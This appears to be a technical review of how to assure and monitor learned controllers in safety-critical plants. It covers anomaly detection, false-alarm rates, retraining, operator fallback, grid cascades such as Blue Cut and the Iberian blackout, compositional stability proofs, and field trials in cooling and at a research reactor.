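| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned model of the craft's motion | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics over a window of time | 38% | 49 |
| Density | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 64% | 132 |
| Distance | 74% | 109 |
| Cumulative sum | 81% | 146 |

Results varied widely between faults, which these averages do not show. The best detector separated sensor noise from normal flight almost perfectly. For gradual wear, the best detector was the learned motion model, which flagged 49% of normal readings. With its own threshold, set at the highest score seen in normal validation flights, it raised an alarm after 326 of the 334 steps on average. A threshold this high avoids false alarms but often delays the alarm until it is useless.

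Industrial data give a better and stranger picture. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on recordings from a real sodium test loop with 143 measurement channels and on a simulated chemical plant. The false-alarm rate was fixed at 0.1%. The classical detectors included a distance score, and the neural ones were an autoencoder, which tries to reproduce its input, and a forecasting network. The table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged:

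| Disturbance | Real loop, classical | Real loop, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Small set-point changes | 100% | 12% | 100% | 1% |
| Loop driven towards instability | 100% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
| Oscillating flow | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Old readings replayed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For seven of the nine disturbances on the real loop, at least one classical detector flagged every disturbed reading, but an owner could not have known in advance which detector would do best on each disturbance. The neural detectors' results on the simulator poorly predicted their results on the real loop, where they never flagged more than 12% of the disturbed readings. Blakely added the disturbances to recorded data from periods that the detectors had also trained on, and nearly all of the record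 was steady operation. Neural detectors might do better during start-ups and shutdowns, but the record contained none.

Detectors that measure different quantities can catch faults that others miss. One of the 11 measured only how fast readings changed, so it rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, whose readings always contain some noise. Detectors that compared levels found the same fault easily. All of the detectors missed replayed readings, presumably because those readings had once been normal. On the tank, however, a replayed level that kept rising after the pump had stopped would fail the consistency check.

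Consistency checks also raise false alarms. *SRLR* (2025) derives rules about how sensor readings should follow from valve and pump positions, and reports a false-positive rate of 0.68%, which would mean about ten false alarms a day at one check a minute. Some of the reported false alarms came after a valve had closed following an overflow, while the water level was still returning to normal.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

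Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some of the network's mistakes and flag some of its correct decisions. It would miss a wrong "run" command on an ordinary evening with the tank at 8.4 metres, because nothing about the input is unusual. It would flag a festival day when the tank's outflow is higher than any in the training data, even if the network runs the pump correctly.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured this difference with two image classifiers and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. They simulated an ideal detector that rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifiers' errors in most cases. It did worse when the images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered, and it also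 rejected many that the classifiers had labelled correctly.

Real detectors do much worse than the ideal one. Dario and colleagues combined all three kinds of monitor on a network that finds runways in images. The network was wrong on 20% of the test images. Together the monitors caught about half of these errors but also rejected correct results on 31% of all the images. The researchers consider this too great a loss of availability for a safety-critical system.

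A water works is in a better position because the guard can check the output directly, blocking "run" at 8.4 metres whether or not the input is familiar. The detector is then most useful for checking the guard's assumptions, such as the maximum drain rate.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how common faults are. If p is the share of checks at which a new fault is present, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

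share of genuine alarms = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose the tank has four faults a year, and a detector that runs once a minute catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The detector runs 525,600 times a year, so operators get about 526 false alarms and 3.8 genuine ones. Only one alarm in 139 is genuine, although the detector is right 99.9% of the time in normal operation. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 138,000 checks. At 95% detection, the best detectors in the spacecraft test would produce more than 500 false alarms a day if they ran once a minute.

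Engineers can require two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them from 526 a year to about one every two years. But successive readings tend to be similar, and if half of all false alarms repeat a minute later, 263 a year remain. The extra minute also lets the water rise by up to half a metre. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, uses a similar rule for the taxiing drone described earlier. Its monitor raises an alarm only if a large heading error lasts about ten seconds, because the controller corrects shorter ones.

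The right threshold therefore depends on what happens after an alarm. If the backup controller takes over for ten minutes, a false alarm slightly reduces performance. In He and Schumann's later design, the monitor first tries another trained network that did better in similar conditions, and uses the conventional fallback only if neither network is good enough. False alarms do more harm if every alarm goes to a person. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they can train operators to ignore alerts, and CISA warns that they distract operators and lead to further errors.

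### Safety performance indicators

Detectors check individual readings, whereas a safety performance indicator tracks whether a claim in the assurance case still holds. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires such indicators, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024). Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means the associated claim is false.

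Lagging indicators count outcomes, such as incidents. The tank's calculations assume 0.088 dangerous control failures a year, so two in one year would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time and would be strong evidence against the assumption. But waiting for failures is a bad way to find out. Leading indicators give earlier warning by testing lesser claims, which can fail while the tank is still safe:

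| Lesser claim | Assumption it protects |
| --- | --- |
| The level never falls faster than 0.17 m a minute | Consumers draw at most 0.2 m a minute |
| The two level sensors differ by less than 0.15 m, averaged over a day | Each sensor errs by at most 0.2 m |
| The pump always stops within 110 seconds | The pump stops within two minutes |
| The guard overrides the network at most three times a month | Dangerous commands are rare |

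Ratiu and colleagues point out that published examples often don't state how an indicator contributes to safety. They also propose indicators that monitor the other indicators. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) argues that a true-or-false verdict gives too little information about how much a violation should weaken the rest of the argument. Such a verdict is probably enough for the tank, since each claim protects one number in the guard's calculation.

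### Ageing sensors, altered plant and new seasons

Slow changes are hard to detect because each day looks like the one before. Suppose one of the tank's level sensors drifts by a centimetre a day while the other stays accurate. The indicator in the table warns after 15 days. After 20 days, the sensor's error exceeds the 0.2 metres that the guard allows for. The interface's fault check triggers only when the two sensors differ by 0.4 metres, which takes 40 days. If both sensors drift in the same way, somebody has to measure the water level independently.

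A detector's model of normal operation also goes out of date. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) lists this among the reasons detectors miss attacks on industrial plants, along with weak signals and badly set thresholds. Updating the model continuously can make matters worse. If the monitor compares each reading from the drifting sensor with its average over the past 30 days, the average drifts too. The gap between the reading and the average never exceeds about 0.15 metres, and the fault gradually becomes part of the monitor's model of normal operation.

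Seasons are easier, because an owner can wait a year before claiming that the training data cover all of them. Until then, there is no evidence that a controller trained on data from April to September can handle frozen pipes, so its operating envelope should exclude them.

A change to the plant can invalidate the guard as well as the network. If the owner installs a pump that raises the level by 0.6 metres a minute instead of 0.5, the highest safe reading for a running pump drops from 8.3 metres to 10 − 0.2 − 0.6 × 3 = 8.0. A proof that the network always commands "stop" above 8.3 metres is still correct, but it no longer shows that the tank is safe.

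### What a new set of weights invalidates

Retraining is the usual response to such changes. It leaves the plant and its limits the same but makes the network a different component.

| Evidence | After retraining |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard analysis, level limits and operating envelope | Survives |
| Guard, backup controller and float switches | Survives, if their design assumed nothing about the network |
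| Proofs about the network's commands | Repeat, or show that the change is small enough |
| Tests and operating hours of the network | Start again |
| Monitors that use the network's outputs or internal values | Refit and test again |
| Monitors that use only the inputs | Survives if the training data are the same |

Guérin and colleagues explain that some monitors have to change after retraining because new weights alter the set of inputs on which the network is right, and therefore which inputs a monitor should reject. The guard's row has a weak point too. A proof that covers every possible command still holds after any retraining, but a margin that engineers found by experiment, as on the path-following robot, may not, because a new network could bring the plant to its limits faster than the old one did.

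Sometimes an old proof can be extended to the new weights. Suppose the pump runs when the network's score is positive, and engineers have proved that the score stays below −0.5 at every reading above 8.3 metres. Developers then retrain only the 64 weights of the last layer, and none changes by more than 0.001. If no unit feeding that layer ever puts out more than 2, then

change in score ≤ 64 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.128

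The new score stays below −0.37, so the command is still "stop". When every layer changes, the bound on the difference is usually too loose to help, and engineers have to run the verifier again. This takes little time for a network as small as the tank's, since verifiers answered each query about the larger ACAS Xu networks in under two minutes.

Deciding what else to redo is mostly a matter of keeping records. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which engineers link each claim to its evidence and to an estimate of the cost of replacing that evidence. After a change, they classify each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain, then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims in order of cost and importance to safety. The team has built only the part used during design, and demonstrated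 it on a hypothetical inspection robot for a nuclear store. Their software updates the assurance argument automatically when results from one verification tool change, but engineers still link the other tool's results by hand.

Owners can then release the new network in stages, keeping the old weights ready to restore. They run it first on recorded data, then in shadow running, then on one guarded tank, and then on the rest. The pace depends on how quickly they can test claims about less serious events, such as guard overrides. If the guard overrode the old network once every ten days on average, 30 days without an override give 95% confidence that the new network is overridden no more often. The same test for dangerous control failures, at a rate of 0.088 a year, would take 34 years. A staged release can therefore catch a clearly worse network within weeks, but it adds almost nothing to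 the evidence about rare accidents.

### The operator as a fallback

When the monitor, the guard and the backup controller cannot deal with a situation, the plan is usually for a person to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned this plan in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then leave people to watch the automation and handle the cases the designers could not automate. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even motivated people cannot watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour. Operators who rarely control a process also lose the skill, and they take over when something is already wrong and the process needs more skill than usual. The most reliable automation may therefore require the most operator training.

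Operators may get little practice from real takeovers. If a plant needs a manual takeover once every two years and ten operators share the shifts equally, each will experience one about every 20 years. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or otherwise giving them simulator practice, though nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. CISA also warns of lost manual skills. It advises owners to write procedures for what to do when a model's output is wrong, and to train staff to check that output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses.

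Whether a takeover can work at all depends on time. An operator has to notice the problem, understand it and act before the plant passes the point of recovery:

| Situation | Time until the last safe command |
| --- | --- |
| Tank at 6 m, pump stuck on "run", no demand | 6 minutes |
| Tank at 6 m, pump off, burst main draining 0.4 m a minute | 8 minutes |
| Tank at 8.5 m, pump running, no demand | 1 minute |
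| Microgrid when the guard switches | Under 10 milliseconds |

Boeing's test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to MCAS, and a pilot at the controls is more alert than an operator on a quiet night shift. An operator cannot serve as the fallback for the microgrid and would be a poor one for a nearly full tank. Six or eight minutes may be enough time to take over, but only if the alarm is believable and the operator is not busy with false alarms.

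The strongest reason to keep a human operator is to handle problems that nobody specified. An operator may hear about a burst main by telephone, realise that both level sensors have frozen, or send a crew to close a valve that no controller can reach. But a single success, like that of the crew who landed the faulty Lion Air aircraft on the flight before it crashed, is little evidence of how often people will succeed. CISA recommends that any process using AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. On the tank, conventional automation should come first, because a float switch needs no practice and gives the operator time to find out what went wrong.

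## Failures that arise between correctly working components

A float switch can protect the tank because the pump can safely stay off. Bloomfield and Rushby give the similar example of a faulty train that fails safely by coming to a halt. A power grid has no such safe stopped state. Generation has to match consumption at every moment, so when a power station shuts down to protect itself, the other stations have to supply its share. If that pushes them past their own limits, they shut down too. A rule that keeps each site safe can therefore make the network less safe.

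Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "system failure" for cases in which components that meet their own requirements interact in a way nobody anticipated. Their examples include the 737 MAX crashes, Chernobyl, and the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket. Two recent grid events show how such failures happen. AI caused neither of them; the equipment ran conventional software with fixed rules, which makes the failures easier to trace than they would be with learned controllers.

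### Solar farms that protected themselves

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California reached a corridor of high-voltage lines and caused 15 short circuits. Protective equipment cleared each one normally, in under a tenth of a second. But after the short circuit at 11:45, solar farms across the region stopped delivering 1,178 megawatts, according to the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The farms' inverters had cut their output in response to their own measurements, although the short circuit had not disconnected any of the farms.

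About 700 megawatts disconnected because inverters measured a grid frequency below 57 hertz. The true frequency never fell below 59.867. An inverter works out the frequency from how fast the voltage wave advances, and a short circuit can make the wave jump. In a simple version of the calculation, a jump of Δφ degrees within a measuring window of T seconds gives

apparent frequency = 60 + Δφ / (360 · T)

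A backward phase jump of 18 degrees looks like a frequency of 57 hertz when measured over one cycle (1/60 of a second), but 59.95 hertz when measured over a whole second. The inverters were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds, so they disconnected before the error could average out.

About 450 megawatts more was lost from inverters that stayed connected but stopped supplying current because the voltage had dropped below 90% of normal. They took about two minutes to return to full output.

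The settings came from a misreading of the rules. NERC's standard listed "instantaneous trip" next to 57 hertz, meaning that a generator was allowed to disconnect at that frequency, but manufacturers thought it was required to. Owners also needed a safety certificate based on a standard for small generators on local lines, where disconnecting during a disturbance had long been the preferred response. That standard conflicted with NERC's requirement to stay connected.

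The western grid absorbed the loss, and its frequency recovered in about seven minutes. But NERC's simulations showed that one short circuit could lower the voltage at 7,200 megawatts of inverters enough to interrupt their output. The manufacturer of the inverters that had misread the frequency agreed to make them wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency. The wider problem continued, and WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* reports that 28 solar and wind units in the western grid lost 1,046 megawatts on 25 March 2024 after another normally cleared fault.

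### The Iberian blackout

At Blue Cut, many devices reacted to the same disturbance at once, whereas in the blackout in Spain on 28 April 2025, each disconnection helped to cause the next. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), presented by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, finds no single root cause and describes the event as the first European blackout due to overvoltage.

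The cascade involved reactive power, which flows back and forth each cycle without doing useful work. A generator that absorbs it lowers the local voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When they cut their output or disconnected, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts disconnect near Granada |
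| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts begin to disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

A small calculation shows why such a sequence may not stop. Suppose each megawatt lost raises the voltage by a kilovolts, and each extra kilovolt disconnects b megawatts. Then

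total loss = first loss · (1 + ab + (ab)² + …)

If ab is 0.5, a first loss of 355 megawatts grows to 710 and stops. If ab is 1 or more, the loss grows until no generators are left to disconnect. The real cascade also had other causes, but Spain's grid left little room for the voltage to rise before generators could disconnect. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that the 400-kilovolt grid could briefly operate at up to 435 kilovolts, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age.

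Some components did not work correctly. Some plants disconnected before the voltage reached the limit they were required to withstand, or disconnected without delay. Some measured the voltage away from the point where they joined the grid, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). Several large conventional generators also failed to control voltage adequately.

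But other parts worked as designed and still made things worse or failed to help, because each safeguard in a network covers only the hazards its designers considered. Half an hour earlier, operators had reconnected lines and reduced exports to damp an oscillation. This worked, but it also raised the voltage. The emergency plans then disconnected customers, as they were designed to do when generation falls short. This could not stop an overvoltage, and it left lines lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage further.

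### Contracts between subsystems

In compositional reasoning, engineers use facts about a network's parts to try to prove that the whole network is safe. In an assume-guarantee proof, they verify each component against its contract. They then check that the guarantees of the component's neighbours satisfy its assumptions, as Zheng and colleagues explain.

The second check can fail even when every component passes the first. Suppose the town's water tank also feeds a second tank on a hill, whose pump lowers the first tank's level by 0.08 metres a minute. Consumers can still lower it by 0.2, so the level can fall by 0.28 metres a minute. The first tank's guard is designed for a fall of at most 0.2, so it allows its pump to stay off at a reading of 2.8 metres. With a sensor error of 0.2 metres, the true level after three minutes could be 2.8 − 0.2 − 0.28 × 3 = 1.76 metres, which is below the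 fire reserve even though both pumps and both controllers have met their specifications.

Contracts can also be circular: area A stays within its limits if area B does, and B stays within its limits if A does. This alone does not prove that either will, since both could fail together. Engineers solve this problem by induction over time. If both areas are within their limits now, and each area's staying within its limits up to now guarantees that the other will do so in the next step, then both will remain within their limits.

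### Two stable controllers that oscillate together

In a closed loop, limits on each side may not be enough, because small effects can grow as they pass back and forth. Take two neighbouring grid areas, each with a controller that corrects the local voltage every ten seconds. The deviations from target, in kilovolts, are x₁ and x₂. Each controller changes its own voltage by −k times the deviation, and a fraction m of that change reaches the neighbour:

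next x₁ = (1 − k) · x₁ − m · k · x₂

next x₂ = (1 − k) · x₂ − m · k · x₁

With k = 1.5 and m = 0.5, either controller works well while the other is switched off. It overshoots, but the error halves every time. If both run and both areas start 1 kilovolt too high, the error grows by a quarter each time:

| Step | Deviation in area 1, its controller alone | Deviation in each area, both controllers |
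| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.56 |
| 3 | −0.13 | −1.95 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 2.44 |

After ten steps the deviation is 9.3 kilovolts. Testing either area alone would not reveal this, nor would checking that each command is the right response to its local reading.

The small-gain condition predicts it. A component's gain γ is the largest factor by which it can amplify a disturbance from its neighbour, measured over the whole course of the disturbance. Two components that are stable alone are also stable together if

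γ₁ · γ₂ < 1

The worst disturbance here is a neighbour that swings up and down by 1 kilovolt at every step. Each swing adds 0.75 kilovolts to the area's own swing A, and half of the area's previous swing remains, so A = 0.75 + 0.5 · A, which gives A = 1.5. Each gain is therefore 1.5, and their product, 2.25, fails the condition. Reducing k to 1.2 lowers each gain to 0.75 and the product to 0.56. The pair is then stable, and the shared error shrinks by a fifth at every step.

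The condition follows from an energy argument. Huang, Häberle and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems*, review a family of such arguments under the name dissipativity. A component with input u and output y has a stored energy V that can never be negative, and its gain is at most γ if

dV/dt ≤ γ² · u² − y²

When each component's output is the other's input, adding the first inequality to c times the second gives

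d(V₁ + c·V₂)/dt ≤ (γ₁² − c) · y₂² + (c·γ₂² − 1) · y₁²

Both brackets are negative if c lies between γ₁² and 1/γ₂². Such a c exists exactly when γ₁ · γ₂ is less than 1, and the combined energy then falls until both outputs die away.

The condition does not distinguish responses that reinforce the neighbour's swing from those that oppose it, so some stable pairs also fail it. The two controllers with k = 1.5 settle if they take turns instead of acting simultaneously, so a proof has to cover both the commands and when they take effect.

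### Tests that each device can pass alone

Passivity is a related condition that does take direction into account. A passive device never gives out more energy than it has taken in and stored. Formally, dV/dt ≤ u · y, where V is the stored energy and u · y is the power supplied to the device. Connecting passive devices cannot create energy, so the network they form is stable. Huang and colleagues report that NERC already requires converters that set their own voltage and frequency to behave passively from 0 to 300 hertz, and that Fingrid, Finland's grid operator, has a similar rule that exempts frequencies around the normal 50 hertz.

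The trouble is that practical converters of this type are not passive at low frequencies, as Gorbunov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic SDP Search for Decentralized Stability Certificates*, point out. Strict passivity would therefore reject many designs that work. They replace it with a looser test. A device's admittance Y is its current response to a small voltage disturbance at each frequency ω. In a simplified form with single complex numbers, the test is

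real part of m(ω) · Y(ω) > 0, for every device and every line, with the same m(ω)

Passivity is the special case m = 1, which requires every response to lie within 90 degrees of the voltage. A device at 100 degrees fails this test, but if the lines are at −60 degrees, an m that turns everything by −20 degrees puts the device at 80 and the lines at −80, so they all pass. An optimisation program searches for the best m at each frequency or proves that none works. Devices and lines that pass can be connected in any arrangement without modelling the whole network. On a standard 39-node test grid with ten converters, a wider range of controller settings passed with this search than with simpler versions of the test, and simulations with randomly placed converters supported the result.

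This test suits opaque components because engineers can measure Y at the device's terminals without seeing its software. However, the proof covers only small disturbances around the operating points they included. An inverter that disconnects at 57 hertz can respond well until it disconnects, so the inverters at Blue Cut would probably have passed the test. Separate rules are therefore needed on when devices may disconnect. A neural controller can also respond quite differently at another operating point, so engineers have to take more measurements.

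In *Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability Analysis*, Han, Xu and Zhang (2026) train a neural network to supply the local stability conditions. The learned conditions reject fewer stable systems than hand-derived conditions do, and they carry over to other systems if the training system is large enough. But an owner who relies on them has a second opaque component to verify, the neural network that produced them.

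### A guard at every site

Simplex guards can also be spread across a network. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, give each site its own guard and backup controller, which use only local measurements and those of direct neighbours. The difficulty is a limit that depends on two sites at once. If P · u₁ + Q · u₂ must not exceed b, neither site can check this without knowing the other's command. The scheme splits the limit in half:

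P · u₁ ≤ b/2 and Q · u₂ ≤ b/2

Suppose two areas can together add up to 100 megawatts to a shared line. Each area's backup controller is limited to 50, even when the other area is adding only 10. This leaves 40 megawatts of capacity unused but requires no agreement between the sites. The guards switch to the backup whenever the worst possible commands from both sites could together exceed the limit before the next decision.

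Mehmood and colleagues prove that the network stays safe if it starts in a recoverable state and every site runs the scheme. The proof also assumes that all sites are the same kind of plant, decide at the same moment and measure their neighbours accurately. In a simulation of 15 robots moving as a flock, the robots came too close together several times without the guards and never with them. The backup was in control only 2.5% of the time.

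There is less evidence for grids. In a two-second simulation of a small microgrid, the guards kept the voltages within limits, but each limit applied to a single node, so the simulation did not test the splitting rule. The main controllers were also conventional. A real grid has many owners and many kinds of equipment, and the proof no longer holds if one neighbour doesn't take part.

### Several learned controllers on one network

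Learned controllers can be trained together, as in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang et al., 2021), where a group of them regulates the voltage of simulated power grids. Controllers can also come from different developers who never train them together, and mobile networks can already run several such AI control programs at once. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026), a review of AI control on these networks, describes one program that raises data speeds by using more equipment while another saves energy by switching equipment off. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they can degrade the service.

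Existing remedies mostly use fixed rules to block one of the conflicting actions, or undo a change after performance drops. Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and rechecking the decision when another program's action breaks one of them. They have outlined a design but not yet tested it. Undoing a change afterwards is reasonable for a slow mobile network, but less so for a grid, where the main Iberian disconnections took about 20 seconds.

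### The same model at many sites

A grid normally benefits from having many small plants, because they rarely fail together. Identical software removes much of this benefit. Suppose 24 solar farms of 50 megawatts each have a 1% chance of disconnecting wrongly during a given disturbance. If they fail independently, the chance of losing four or more (at least 200 megawatts) is about 1 in 11,000. If they all run the same model on similar measurements, they may always fail together, which would make the chance of losing all 1,200 megawatts 1 in 100. The average loss is 12 megawatts in both cases, so reliability figures for single sites would not show the difference.

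Blue Cut is the closest real example of this common-cause failure. When manufacturers replayed recordings of the short circuit into their inverters, one model misread the frequency as close to 57 hertz. A learned controller sold to many sites could have the same weakness even if no one wrote the faulty rule down. Retraining adds a risk if the vendor updates every site on the same day.

### Proofs without a model of the whole grid

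The main objection to compositional proofs is that they usually require knowing the dynamics of the whole network. The shortage of accurate models that Samari and colleagues describe for single plants therefore affects these proofs too. *Compositional and Equilibrium-Free Stability Certification for Power Systems* (2025) gives each subsystem a condition that can be checked separately, but it also needs a condition on how the network couples the subsystems. Grid operators rarely have a detailed model of the whole system, and vendors usually disclose only black-box simulations of their devices.

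In Spain, local network operators had no actual production data for generators below 1 megawatt, mostly rooftop solar, and investigators could not explain some of the disconnections because records were missing, pv magazine reported. Experts could not fully reconstruct the network's behaviour in a year, so an operator can hardly be expected to model it in advance.

One reply is to set interface limits strict enough to work in any network, as the passivity rules try to do. This is the strongest reply because it relies on a measurement each vendor can make rather than a model nobody has. The drawback is that some good designs fail the test.

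Staged rollout is another option. It limits the damage from an early mistake, but interactions may appear only when enough sites have joined. Suppose several areas use the voltage controller from the earlier example, now with k = 1 and m = 0.3 between every pair. After a disturbance shared by all the areas, this much of the deviation remains one step later, with its sign reversed:

| Areas with the controller | Deviation remaining after one step |
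| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 120% |

Four areas could run for years without an incident, and adding a fifth would make the whole group unstable. Engineers can detect the problem in advance only if they measure how quickly disturbances die out as each area is added. Incident counts would show nothing wrong until the fifth area joined.

Operators could also limit how much generating capacity any one model controls. They already hold enough reserve to cover their largest single loss. If that reserve is 1,000 megawatts and the region has 10,000 megawatts of solar capacity, no model should control more than 10% of that capacity. Operators could apply this cap without knowing how a model works, as long as they have a record of where it runs. The cap would not have prevented all of the Blue Cut loss, because 450 megawatts paused for low voltage under a setting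 common to most installed inverters. A cap would therefore also have to count settings that different products share. Such settings can be hard to change later. One manufacturer told NERC that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage.

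## Learned controllers in service and on trial

Few learned controllers can yet disconnect a region's generators. The best-documented ones on real plants either advise people or adjust slow processes within limits that a conventional system enforces. In 2026, suppliers offered AI to nearly all of the 94 US nuclear reactors, and most of the offers were accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). But the example given is NIVA, which is a virtual assistant rather than a reactor controller.

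### Cooling data centres and buildings

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first built a system that recommended changes to the cooling of Google's data centres for operators to carry out. In August 2018 the two companies announced that a newer version was controlling the cooling directly at several sites. Every five minutes it collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system then chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met the safety constraints.

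Google and DeepMind listed eight safety measures for their AI cooling controller. The controller discarded actions whose effects were too uncertain. It checked the rest against the operators' constraints, and the site's own control system checked the chosen instruction again. Monitoring continued afterwards, and a violation switched the cooling system to a neutral state. Conventional rules were the backup, and control transferred to them gradually to prevent sudden changes. The cloud software communicated constantly with the site, and operators could take over at any time.

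This is close to the Simplex architecture. The local check is probably the most valuable measure because it works even if the networks and their uncertainty estimates are wrong.

When autonomous control began, energy use per unit of cooling was 12% lower than before, and nine months later it was about 30% lower. Both figures are relative to the sites' own past, so changes in weather, load or equipment may explain part of the gain. The companies did not say how often the local system rejected an instruction or the backup took over, which a safety engineer would need to know more than the energy savings.

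In 2022, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind and Google described later trials, run with the building-systems company Trane at two commercial sites. The learned and conventional controllers alternated, so both faced similar conditions. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These savings are smaller than Google's earlier ones but more convincing, because the comparison was better.

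Cooling is also a forgiving place to start. Conventional rules already work, and a five-minute decision cycle leaves time to use them.

### Transmission grids and water works

Trials on transmission grids have usually stopped short of direct control. In 2020, Diao, Shi and colleagues described a prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power in China. Every five minutes it received a snapshot of the real grid, and in under a second it calculated settings to keep voltages within limits and reduce losses. The published evidence comes from numerical studies on those snapshots, which, like shadow running, do not test the controller in a closed loop with the grid.

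Controllers can also relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect at substations, which is called topology control. RTE, the French transmission operator, has organised competitions in which learned controllers do this on simulated grids. In a 2021 edition, the controllers also had to warn a human operator when they predicted that they would fail. This ability is useful to test, but a controller that can't detect an unfamiliar situation will not give the warning.

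Janjua and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement-learning methods to predict sensor readings at a working drinking-water plant in Canada, as a step towards control. A model that kept learning during operation predicted better than one whose weights stayed fixed. This is awkward for an assessor because the better model is in effect always being retrained.

K-water, South Korea's state water company, uses models to set chemical doses at its Hwaseong works. The company has publicised savings in chemicals, power and labour. These are good reasons to want such a system, but they provide little evidence of what happens when a sensor fails.

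### Remote control of a research reactor

PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, produces about as much power as ten microwave ovens use (Purdue University, *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*, 2026). Researchers in Idaho adjusted its power remotely and automatically, without anyone on site moving a control rod by hand (Idaho National Laboratory, *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, 2026). The test linked computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a cloud service in Virginia. The laboratory announced it on 13 July, and in September *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reported what appears to be the same test.

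Idaho National Laboratory says the team began with an ordinary digital control loop and then added a reinforcement-learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The laboratory does not say whether the model's own commands moved the real rod, how long the test lasted or how closely the power followed its target.

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026), Purdue's technical paper, does not establish that a learned component controlled the reactor. It lists reinforcement learning among the methods available for controlling the rod, but shows results only for two conventional methods. A PID controller responds to the size, duration and rate of change of an error, while model predictive control plans several steps ahead with a model of the plant. In the paper's demonstration over a full operating cycle, the twin advised operators.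 The laboratory's announcement supports only the weaker claim that a learned component was part of the loop.

The main safeguards do not depend on the answer. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a data diode, and commands go to a separate testbed, which sits in the reactor pool and moves an auxiliary rod containing indium foils. The remote controller cannot control the three ordinary control rods or the safety system.

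The auxiliary rod can also change the reactor only slightly. Engineers measure such a change as reactivity ρ. The reactor period T, the time in which power grows by a factor of 2.718, follows from

ρ = l/T + sum over i of βᵢ / (1 + λᵢ · T)

Here l is the average lifetime of a neutron, and the βᵢ are the shares of neutrons that appear late, in six groups with decay rates λᵢ. If the rod's full travel were worth a reactivity of 0.0005, T would be about 134 seconds with Purdue's values for the six groups. Power would then take about a minute and a half to double, even if the controller got stuck on its worst command. Power can surge in a fraction of a second only if ρ exceeds the total late share, about 0.0075. Theos and colleagues measured the real rod's effect at each position, so engineers can calculate how fast it could raise power without knowing anything about the model that moves it.

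### What the reactor experiments revealed

The reactor's digital twin has one second to complete each cycle. Encrypted transmission took about 390 milliseconds, leaving 610 milliseconds for everything else. The models of power and reactivity met this deadline, but the three-dimensional display of the neutron flux sometimes missed it. The researchers propose refreshing the display less often, which is reasonable because no other module waits for it.

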